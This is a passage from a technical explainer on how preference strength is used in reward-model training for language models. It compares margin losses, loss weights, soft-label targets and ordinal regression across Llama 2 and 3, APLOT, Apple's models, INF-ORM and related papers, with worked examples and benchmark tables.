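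Small accuracy gains are roughly what one would expect from the loss gradient. Accuracy depends only on whether the preferred response scores higher than the other, and a margin adds relatively little gradient for pairs the model has badly misordered. The margin mainly changes the size of the gap between the two scores.

That effect showed up in the test scores, which formed a broad distribution without a margin. Adding a margin moved them towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Lambert groups the margin loss with regularization, meaning methods that restrain a model during training, but here it made the scores more extreme.

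Touvron and colleagues were concerned about the split because reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. One such algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Meta used in the last stage of training Llama 2's chat model. The 80% pair from the earlier calculation shows how this could matter. If the two responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength β is 1, the best language model would choose A 80% of the time with the ordinary gap of 1.39, and 98% of the time with the gap of 4.10 that a margin of 3 produces. The margin would therefore make the language model much less varied, even though the annotators' labels are the same.

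Meta's loss also requires a grade for every pair. Roughly half of the helpfulness model's training data came from outside Meta's helpfulness comparisons, and part of that was open-source data without Meta's four grades. Touvron and colleagues define the margin only as a function of the grade and do not say what margin the ungraded pairs received. A margin of 0, the obvious default, would treat all of them as the weakest preferences.

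### Llama 3 drops the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept Llama 2's reward model objective but dropped the margin term after seeing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". It gives no figures for how quickly the benefit shrank.

One possible reason is that the margin affected fewer pairs by then. While Meta was collecting data for Llama 2, its chat models improved, and annotators increasingly chose "negligibly better / unsure", the grade with a margin of 0. However, the Llama 3 team filtered out pairs with similar responses before training, which should have removed many of these cases. A more general explanation is that a larger dataset contains more pairs that resemble one another, so a reward model can learn which preferences are reliable from how consistently similar pairs are labelled. The grades would then add less information.

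Preference strength still influenced Llama 3's reward model because the filter selected training pairs partly by strength. If most of the remaining pairs show clear preferences, their margins would have varied less, so the margin term would have contributed less.

### Margins computed from the model's own scores

Graded comparisons cost money and many datasets lack them, so researchers have tried to calculate a margin without asking annotators. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes margins that adapt to the reward model's confidence. As Chittepu and colleagues describe the method, the margin is the average reward gap in the current training batch. A pair with an average gap therefore always has a pull of 0.50, however long training runs. Pairs with smaller gaps have a stronger pull, and those with larger gaps have a weaker one.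 The margin depends on the model's progress on the batch and contains no information about how strongly anyone preferred the answer.

*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own margin, which is meant to be large when the two responses are similar and the reward model barely separates them. This is nearly the reverse of Llama 2's rule, which gives similar responses small margins. The typo pair would get a margin of 0 or 1/3 under Meta's small scheme, but Li and colleagues want training to concentrate on pairs like it.

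Their method uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Take every chosen response i and every rejected response j, including those from different prompts, and compute a cost, C = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − σ(score of i − score of j)). The similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses with their prompts.
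2. Find the cheapest way to match all the chosen responses to the rejected ones. One response can be spread over several partners, and an added entropy term encourages some spreading.
3. Set each pair's margin to the cost of the matches assigned to its chosen response.

For instance, the loss is 0.70 for two responses with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores. It is about 0.12 if the similarity is 0.2 and the chosen response scores 3 points higher.

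The matching step complicates the stated aim. A pair's two responses share a prompt, so they will often be among the most similar in the batch and have a high matching cost. A minimum-cost plan tends to avoid such matches, so a pair's margin may depend mostly on rejected responses to other prompts. Score differences across prompts are also hard to interpret, because the comparisons don't fix each prompt's zero point. The size of the margin is unclear too. If each chosen response has a weight of 1/N, as the published definition of the two distributions implies, a batch of 128 pairs can't produce a margin above 0.008, which is too small to have much effect. The code may rescale the margins, and they could then reach 1.

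Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons and tested it on four sets of preference data. One set came from the same source as the training data. Another was RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning.

| Test set | No margin | Constant margin of 1 | APLOT |
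|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as training) | 68.8 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 69.8 | 81.3 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench average | 64.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |

These gains are much larger than Llama 2's, but Li and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for some of the lead. In another test, they trained on 20,000 comparisons from a different dataset, with noise added to 20% of the labels. APLOT averaged 76.2 on the first three test sets, against 74.0 for a constant margin and 72.4 for none. Its lead over the constant margin was 2.2 points, compared with 6.6 on the same sets in the first experiment.

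APLOT had mixed results with an 8-billion-parameter model. A general language model trained with APLOT on the Skywork preference dataset scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 of an existing Skywork reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, it scored 71.7 and the Skywork model scored 70.1. Further training the Skywork model with APLOT raised its RewardBench score to 94.4, but the comparison doesn't include the same further training without a margin.

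Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among up to 405 responses per prompt, then scored the choices with a larger reward model. The scores for APLOT's choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew. For several other methods, the scores levelled off or fell beyond roughly 20 candidates, which suggests that they were choosing responses their reward models had overrated. This test is better evidence of practical value than benchmark accuracy, although its scores also came from a reward model.

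### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues still ask a judge about preference strength, but they don't ask for grades. The judge sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. The researchers call this a preference over preferences. The prompts can differ, so in principle a judge could compare preferences from different datasets, even if their label scales are incompatible. But each judgement requires reading up to two prompts and four responses.

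The loss uses the weaker preference's current reward gap as the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

If the stronger pair has a gap of 2 and the weaker pair has a gap of 1.5, the stronger pair's pull is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If the weaker pair's gap is 4 instead, the pull rises to σ(2), or 0.88. Training treats Δ_weak as a fixed number because otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker pair's gap until its two responses were in the wrong order.

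The margin is a gap that grows during training, which could make the loss unstable. Chittepu and colleagues therefore keep the margin between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

They tested the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an implicit reward from how much more likely a response has become since training began. The formula also works for an ordinary reward model, but they didn't test that.

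The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter language model and about 60,000 preferences from UltraFeedback. The researchers used the gaps between UltraFeedback's scores to derive 120,000 preferences over preferences in two ways. In equal sampling, each preference was the stronger one in two comparisons. In random sampling, they drew two preferences at random and labelled which was stronger. Each preference then appears in four comparisons on average, but trains the model only when it is the stronger one. The strongest preferences therefore train the model in about four comparisons, the median preference in two and the weakest in almost none. Random sampling thus combines a margin with a weight that grows with preference strength.

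The table compares six versions of DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which UltraRM preferred a model's response to that of the model trained without a margin. UltraRM is a reward model that UltraFeedback's creators trained with their own margins.

| Training method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2 | 75.5 | – |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
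| Score gap as margin | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Score gap as weight | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Preferences over preferences, equal sampling | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| Preferences over preferences, random sampling | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |

Equal sampling gave by far the best accuracy on UltraFeedback but led to worse responses than random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues found it did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones, and they suspect it overfitted to noise in the weak ones. Accuracy with every pair weighted equally can therefore be a poor guide to which margin produces the better language model.

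Random sampling had the highest win rate, but it led score-gap margins by 1.1 points, which is about as large as the uncertainty on each figure. Any real advantage could come partly from the size of the margins. The score-gap method used differences in UltraFeedback scores directly as margins, and there is no reason to expect one point on that scale to equal one unit of reward. Preferences over preferences always produces a margin in the model's own units.

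In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger. Random sampling had a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for score-gap margins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality that corrects for length, random sampling scored 11.1% against 10.4%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.8% without a margin. The method's advantage in this test therefore depends heavily on UltraRM's judgments, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of the prompts used to compare them.

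Chittepu and colleagues also report that random sampling leads score-gap margins by 17 points when only 7,500 preferences are available. That figure comes from using four or eight times as many comparisons as preferences, which also means more training. With equal numbers, random sampling had a win rate of 57%, below the 60% for score-gap margins. On the full dataset, the researchers gave the other methods a second pass to check the effect of extra training, and none overtook random sampling.

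A test with noisy judgements gives some reason to doubt that strength labels explain all of the benefit. The researchers flipped judgements at random, most often when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise setting, even preferences whose score gaps differed by 9 points, the most that a ten-point scale allows, would keep the correct label only 64% of the time. Yet random sampling had a win rate of 59%, up from 56% at the lowest noise setting, and its accuracy rose slightly. Flipping labels without regard to strength did lower the win rate, so the evidence conflicts. Still, some of the gain probably comes from having a margin at all, because nearly random judgements produced a win rate of 59% and a constant margin of 1 reached 54.9% without any strength labels.

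## Preference strength as a weight or a target probability

A margin adds little gradient to pairs that the reward model ranks badly wrong. If strong preferences should count for more at every gap, a developer can multiply the loss by a weight w instead:

−w log σ(Δ).

Wang and colleagues introduced this scaled loss for HelpSteer2-Preference, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". They compare it to sampling stronger pairs more often. A weight of 3 is exactly equivalent to putting three copies of the pair in the same training batch. The table compares how strongly the plain loss, a margin of 3 and a weight of 3 push towards a wider gap.

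| Reward gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The weight, unlike the margin, adds most of its pull where the model has a strong preference in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues compare losses to argue for using preference strength as a weight. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, and they suggest that the higher loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. But the margin loss still widens the gap for that pair. Harm to other pairs is more plausible, because they all share one network and some may still be in the wrong order.

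Only the ratios between weights matter much, because Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Weights of 10, 20 and 30 would do almost the same as 1, 2 and 3, but margins of 10, 20 and 30 would produce a very different reward model.

### Intensity against head count

If every judge prefers the same response, the scaled loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as the plain loss does. When judges disagree, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight for A to the total weight for B.

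Suppose one judge calls A much better (weight 3) and three judges call B slightly better (weight 1 each). Under the plain loss, A has one vote and B has three, so the best gap is ln(1/3), or −1.10, and the model predicts that 75% of judges prefer B. Under the scaled loss, each side has a total weight of 3, so the best gap is 0 and the model predicts an even split.

An even split is wrong as a prediction of what the next judge will choose, but it could be right as an estimate of which response does more good overall, provided that "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better". That ratio is a convention, though, and judges use grades differently, so a judge who habitually gives the top grade gets three times the influence of a cautious one.

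If all the judges use the same grade, the weights cancel. When 8 in 10 prefer A, the best gap is 1.39 whether they all say "slightly better" or "much better". The typo pair from earlier still has a best gap of about 4.6 if 99% of judges agree on it, however trivial they think the typo is. So a weight makes strong preferences count more in the loss, but it doesn't by itself make their gaps larger.

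HelpSteer2-Preference keeps one combined grade per pair, so judges of the same pair can't outweigh each other during training, but similar pairs can. If some prompts favour a short answer and others a detailed one, a reward model that can't distinguish those prompts will prefer whichever kind of answer has more total weight in the training data.

Weights can also be justified by annotator error, regardless of how much better one response is. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, so giving those pairs less weight reduces the effect of the mistakes. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta in effect gave such pairs a weight of zero for Llama 3, discarding all pairs below the top two grades and treating those two grades alike.

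### INF-ORM's weights of 1, 3 and 10

In *INF Outcome Reward Model*, Yang, Qu and Tan (2024) describe INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained with steeper weights. They took the 80,000 pairs in the Skywork preference dataset, which record only which response is preferred, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each preferred response as slightly better, better or much better. They first gave these grades weights of 1, 2 and 3, then changed the weights to 1, 3 and 10. They say performance improved but give no figures.

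These numbers are easy to mistake for margins, partly because some papers call any number derived from preference strength a margin, even when it multiplies the loss. At a reward gap of 10, the odds are already 22,000 to 1 in favor of the preferred response. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap still has a size of 0.50 with a margin of 10, but only 0.0005 with a weight of 10.

If one judge rates A "much better" and three rate B "slightly better", the loss with INF-ORM's weights is lowest at a reward gap of ln(10/3), or 1.20. A model with that gap would predict that 77% of judges prefer A, when only one in four did.

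Steep weights also make training depend on fewer pairs. If the three grades were equally common, "much better" pairs would have 50% of the total weight with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 71% with weights of 1, 3 and 10. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, would be 86% of the actual number of pairs for the first set and 59% for the second. Steep weights may still be worth using if the labels on strong pairs are much more reliable.

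INF-ORM led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 with a score of 95.1, but this is weak evidence that weighting pairs by preference strength helped. Yang, Qu and Tan also replaced the usual linear score layer with a small two-layer network and averaged two trained models, which scored 94.3 and 94.4 separately. A smaller 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on the same pairs without GPT-4o's grades, had already scored 94.3.

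### Soft labels and finite gaps

A soft label changes the target instead of the weight. The developer chooses a probability p that the labelled winner is preferred, and the loss becomes

−p log σ(Δ) − (1−p) log σ(−Δ).

This is the same as the earlier average loss for a pair labelled by many people, except that p comes from the grade on a single label instead of a count of votes. The reward gap that minimizes the loss is again ln(p/(1−p)).

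Apple used soft labels for the reward model behind its 2024 language models. Its annotators chose among four grades that closely match Llama 2's, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) gives the target probability p for each. The pull in the table is p − σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap, and training narrows the gap when the pull is negative.

| Grade | Target p | Best gap | Pull at a gap of 0 | Pull at a gap of 3 |
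|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | −0.00 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

When the reward gap is 0, the strongest grade produces three times the gradient of the weakest, the same ratio as between HelpSteer2's largest and smallest weights. Soft labels therefore act much like weights early in training. Later they limit the gap, which neither a weight nor a margin does for a pair with a single label.

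The source of that limit is clearer if the loss is rearranged. Because log σ(−Δ) equals log σ(Δ) − Δ, the soft-label loss is the same as

−log σ(Δ) + (1−p)Δ.

The loss with a target probability p equals the plain loss plus 1−p times the reward gap. A target of 0.95 therefore adds 0.05 per unit of gap, and a target of 0.65 adds 0.35.

This limit could help even if the grades contained no useful information. Label smoothing gives every pair the same target, such as 0.9, which limits all the reward gaps without using preference strength. To test whether the grades matter, researchers need to compare graded targets with a constant target as well as with the plain loss.

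Apple set its targets by hand, spacing them almost evenly as probabilities but not as rewards. Going up from the lowest grade, the successive steps add 0.48, 0.64 and 1.21 to the best reward gap. The gap is especially sensitive to the top target: raising that target from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the gap from 2.94 to 4.60. A small change in a hand-picked probability could therefore noticeably change a language model trained on these rewards.

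The 2024 paper reports that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss but gives no numbers. Apple's reward model had four extra outputs that predicted grades for instruction-following, verbosity, truthfulness and harmlessness, which improved accuracy. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports training a reward model in a similar way, with a preference loss and separate grades for each response.

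The strongest preferences may benefit most from a limit on how closely the model fits them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that training loss fell fastest on the 10% of pairs with the strongest estimated preferences, while loss on held-out data rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining them with a margin that varied with preference strength worked particularly well.

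### Targets from score gaps

UltraFeedback has scores instead of verbal grades. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the difference between two scores, m, into a target:

p = σ(γm).

The constant γ sets how quickly the target approaches 1. Substituting this target into ln(p/(1−p)) gives a best reward gap of γm. The method therefore fits the reward gap to a fixed multiple of the score gap and, despite its name, has no margin inside the logistic function.

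Kim and colleagues illustrate soft labels with a request for an acrostic poem on the letters ABC. A response that scores 10 has a target probability of 0.95 against a poem that ignores the acrostic and scores 1, and about 0.7 against a plain but correct poem that scores 7. Both targets are close to those given by γ = 0.3. With γ = 2.2, one of the values they plot, a three-point difference would have a target of 0.999, and the soft labels would be almost as extreme as ordinary ones.

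γ converts between judge scores and reward. Kim and colleagues chose it by accuracy on validation data, which is a questionable guide because accuracy wouldn't change if every reward gap doubled. Repeated human labels would be a better basis, because they show how often people prefer a response that the judge scores, for example, three points higher.

They also applied the method to 55,000 examples from SHP, deriving scores from each comment's net votes. If the target depends on the difference in votes rather than on SHP's own ratio, scores of 40 and 10 would get five times the reward gap of scores of 8 and 2, though the ratios are equal. That gives more credit to comments with more votes, but it also inflates the gaps in busy forums.

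In the main tests, Kim and colleagues trained language models directly with DPO. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and training data | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

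Soft targets helped much more on SHP, where ordinary DPO made the larger model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because human preferences are noisy. Their explanation fits the loss, because a pair with a small vote difference gets a target near 0.5, so a mistaken label on it does little harm. With UltraFeedback, the 2B model gained almost nothing. The 7B model trained on UltraFeedback improved from 73.0 to 75.6 on RewardBench, although its safety score fell from 73.7 to 71.1.

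### When soft labels are unbiased

A soft label is supposed to be a probability, but an annotator who says "slightly better" hasn't stated one. Liu and colleagues give a condition under which training on such labels still gives the right reward gap. Let Z be the number assigned to a judge's label, from 0 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). For every pair, the average of Z over all possible judges must equal the share of people who prefer A.

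Ordinary votes meet the condition automatically. If 80% of people prefer A, then 80% of labels are 1, 20% are 0, and the average is 0.8. Graded labels may not meet it. Suppose the same 80% call A slightly better, for a Z of 0.75, and the other 20% call B slightly better, for a Z of 0.25. The average is then 0.65, so the best gap is 0.62 instead of the 1.39 that ordinary votes would give. Averaging these labels counts the closeness of the pair twice, once in the mild grades and again in the split between judges.

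The typo pair fails the condition badly. Everyone prefers the clean response, so the average should be 1, but everyone also thinks the difference is slight, so the average is 0.75. The roast pair meets the condition because strong preferences split evenly average to 0.5. In general, labels that describe the size of a difference will meet the condition only by chance. It isn't enough for the targets to be right on average across a dataset, because opposite errors elsewhere can cancel the errors on pairs like the typo pair.

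Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would fix the typo pair, since an annotator would realise that nearly everyone prefers the clean version. But it asks annotators to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest, reported in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was within a pound of the truth. Averaging removes errors only when some guesses are too high and others too low. If most annotators wrongly expect the public to dislike long answers, adding more annotators won't correct that error.

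When the condition holds, graded labels and ordinary votes have the same average loss, so with unlimited data they produce the same reward model. Graded labels are less noisy, however. If 80% of people prefer the same response in a pair, ordinary votes of 0 or 1 have a variance of 0.16. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the condition can hold with 60% of labels at 1 and 40% at 0.5, which lowers the variance to 0.06. If the scale includes 0.8 and every judge gives that label, the variance is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of models can fit random noise.

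Their experiment confirms the benefit under favourable conditions. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to assign a probability to each pair in the Skywork dataset, then converted the probabilities into labels with different numbers of levels. They trained two small models five times each on every set of labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
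|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |

Most of the gain comes from adding a third level. The differences were below one percentage point on held-out pairs from the Skywork dataset itself.

Liu and colleagues generated these labels to meet the condition, so the results don't show that human grades would work as well. Finer labels also carry more information from the large model, so some of the improvement would be expected whenever a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs.

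### The matched comparison on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs with preference grades of 1 to 3, which the margin loss used as margins and the scaled loss used as weights. They then repeated the training, this time starting from a regression reward model already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings. They scored all the models on RewardBench.

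| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. The plain loss lowered that score slightly, the loss with a margin left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it.

The scaled loss came first from both starting points, which is encouraging, but the two tests share the same pairs and benchmark. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so each score has a sampling error of at least half a point. All the losses were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between them are more reliable than that, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. After finding that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench's, they removed those prompts and retrained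 the best scaled model. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a drop of 0.4 points, compared with the scaled loss's earlier lead of 0.7 points over the margin loss.

Choosing which model to report adds more uncertainty. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates. One pass over the data takes only about 53 training steps, and they tested up to four saved versions of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. They selected models the same way for all three losses, but small differences between the selected models could be luck. The comparison may also have put the margin at a disadvantage because it used only one set of margins, and their size matters in a way that the overall size of the weights doesn't.

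Some of the losses differ much more in individual categories than on average. When training started from the language model, the plain and margin losses both averaged 91.5, but the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. The scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the plain loss on Chat-Hard, the category with the closest conversational pairs, and 1.9 points lower on reasoning. Based on these results, a developer who mainly cares about mathematics and code could reasonably prefer the plain loss.

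The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the three losses to train language models with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the scaled version scored 52.9, against 52.8 for plain and 52.6 for margin, with uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way. The margin version led by 0.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the scaled version scored highest on MT-Bench, at 8.74 against 8.66 and 8.58.

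Evidence from another dataset, MultiPref, is also modest. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref's "slight" and "clear" preferences to rank pairs by strength, which improved the RewardBench score by 0.6 points over the plain loss, a difference well within chance (p = 0.41). Its loss isn't the scaled loss, so the result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, but it suggests that strength labels don't reliably produce a large gain. In the same experiments, the plain loss was most accurate on MultiPref after two passes over the data, but did better on RewardBench after three. The ranking of losses could similarly depend on the test.

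RewardBench checks only whether a model scores the better response higher, so it can't show whether the gaps between rewards are sensible sizes. Wang and colleagues' final model combined the scaled loss with a step that exaggerates the changes made in training. It scored 94.1 on RewardBench, with rewards ranging from −33.5 to 2.7. A gap of 10 points would imply near certainty about which response people prefer, and the scaled loss doesn't prevent such gaps.

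Better data may matter more than the choice among these losses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduces data covering a wider range of tasks and languages, and reports reward models that score 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the previous best. That gain is far larger than the 1.2 points between the plain and scaled losses, although the data may not explain all of it and scores on these benchmarks aren't comparable with RewardBench scores.

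### The weights already in the ordinary loss

The plain Bradley-Terry loss already weights pairs unequally before a developer adds any weights. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gives larger updates to pairs whose responses have more different representations in the network.

The effect comes from the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's representation, h. The gradient for the weights in that sum has size

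(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

The first factor is the familiar pull, and the second is the distance between the two responses' representations. If two pairs have a reward gap of 0 but the representations in one are four times as far apart, that pair changes the last layer four times as much. Under plain gradient descent, its reward gap then moves 16 times as far, because the distance counts once in the update and again when the new weights score the responses. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only that, under a smoothness assumption, the gradient has an upper limit that grows with distance. But when they grouped real pairs with nearly the same reward gap, the full gradients increased with distance.

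On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. For example, two programs may differ only in one line that makes the second useless. A judge would call the working program much better, yet the pair gets a small update. A refusal and a harmful answer look very different, so a safety pair gets a large update. A strength weight of 3 could make up for a small distance, or it could further increase an update that is already large.

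Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, corrects for distance by weighting each pair. The weight is the recent average distance divided by the pair's distance, so a pair at half the average gets a weight of 2 and one at twice the average gets 0.5. They tested it on models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and report gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. The weight uses no information from annotators, and one could multiply it by a strength weight without conflict.

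Giving more weight to pairs of similar responses is risky because some of those responses are also similar in quality. The typo pair would probably get a high weight, and so would two equally good paraphrases whose label is nearly random. Xie and colleagues argue that in carefully curated data, small distances often mark real distinctions the model hasn't learned yet. In noisier data, the same weights could amplify mistakes.

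### The best gap under each method

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that margins, weights and soft labels all depend on numbers that developers pick by hand, without a model of how people choose a grade, and must pick again whenever the grades change. The researchers propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data, and compare this approach with all three methods. Their objection is a fair criticism of margins and weights, but less so of soft labels, which have a clear meaning when Liu and colleagues' condition holds.

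The choice of method can matter as much as the numbers. In the table, positive gaps favour A. "Much better" has a margin of 3, a weight of 3 or a target of 0.95, and "slightly better" has a margin of 1, a weight of 1 or a target of 0.75.

| | Plain loss | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for one label | −log σ(Δ) | −log σ(Δ − m) | −w log σ(Δ) | −p log σ(Δ) − (1−p) log σ(−Δ) |
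| Pull towards a wider gap | σ(−Δ) | σ(m − Δ) | w σ(−Δ) | p − σ(Δ) |
| Best gap if all judges call A much better | No limit | No limit | No limit | 2.94 |
| Best gap if all judges call A slightly better | No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.10 |
| Best gap if 80% call A much better and 20% call B much better | 1.39 | 4.10 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Best gap if 80% call A slightly better and 20% call B slightly better | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
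| Best gap if one judge calls A much better and three call B slightly better | −1.10 | −1.71 | 0 | −0.30 |

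## Learning the boundaries between preference levels

Afsharrad and colleagues replace hand-picked margins, weights and target probabilities with ordinal regression, a statistical method for outcomes that fall into ordered categories, such as mild, moderate and severe symptoms.

The method assumes that each judge sees the reward gap with some random error added. Cut-points divide the range of perceived gaps into intervals, one for each preference level, and the judge's label is the interval in which the perceived gap falls. Three grades in each direction plus a middle level make seven levels, which need six cut-points. Training adjusts the cut-points and the reward model together. If judges rarely use the top grade, for example, its cut-point tends to move outwards. The trained reward model still gives one number per response, and the cut-points are needed afterwards only to convert a gap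 back into a grade.

### The ordered-logit probability

If the random error follows the logistic distribution, the result is the ordered-logit model. The probability that a label lies above a cut-point c is σ(Δ − c), so with a single cut-point at 0 the model is simply Bradley-Terry. A level between cut-points a and b has probability

σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the level that the judge chose. The highest level has no upper cut-point, so its first term is 1. The lowest level has no lower cut-point, so its second term is 0.

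Suppose the cut-points are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A scores 1 point higher than B. The label "A slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, so its probability is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or about 24.5%. The table gives all seven levels. A positive pull means training on that label raises A's score relative to B's.

| Label | Perceived gap | Probability at a gap of 1 | Pull at a gap of 1 | Best gap if every judge gives this label |
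|---|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −3 | 1.8% | −0.98 | No limit |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% | −0.91 | −2.25 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | −0.74 | −1 |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | −0.44 | 0 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 0 | 1 |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| A much better | Above 3 | 11.9% | 0.88 | No limit |

The gap of 1 lies inside the "slightly better" interval, but "better" is the most likely label because its interval is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues describe two ways to predict the label: choosing the one whose interval contains the gap, or choosing the most probable one. They call these methods equivalent, but the two give different labels in this example.

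At a reward gap of 1, judges favour A 62% of the time and B 18%, so the odds are about 3.4 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the same gap gives odds of 2.7 to 1. With a middle level, the reward gap therefore no longer equals the log-odds that A beats B.

The pull of a label with cut-points a and b is σ(b − Δ) + σ(a − Δ) − 1, which is zero when the gap Δ is halfway between them. Each inner grade therefore has a finite best gap, as soft labels do. The top grade has no finite best gap because its loss is −log σ(Δ − 3), which is the margin loss with a margin of 3. Ordinal regression thus behaves like a learned margin for the strongest preferences and like a soft label for the rest. When one judge calls A much better and three call B slightly better, the best gap with these cut-points is −0.29, almost the same as the −0.30 that soft labels gave.

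The model applies one set of cut-points and one amount of random error to every pair, so it fits the typo and roast pairs poorly. If every judge calls the typo-free response slightly better, the best-fitting gap is 1, but at that gap the model predicts that only a quarter of judges will say "slightly better" and that 18% will prefer the response with the typo. For the roast pair, where judges split evenly between the two strongest grades, the best-fitting gap is 0, and the model predicts that fewer than 10% of judges will use either of those grades. Learning the cut-points replaces guesses about the size of each grade, but the model still can't represent how much judges disagree about a particular pair.

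### An older model from statistics

Afsharrad and colleagues call their work the first principled framework for training reward models on ordinal preferences, and write that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning before. That may be true of reward models for language models, if "framework" means one with learned cut-points, but the underlying probability model is several decades old.

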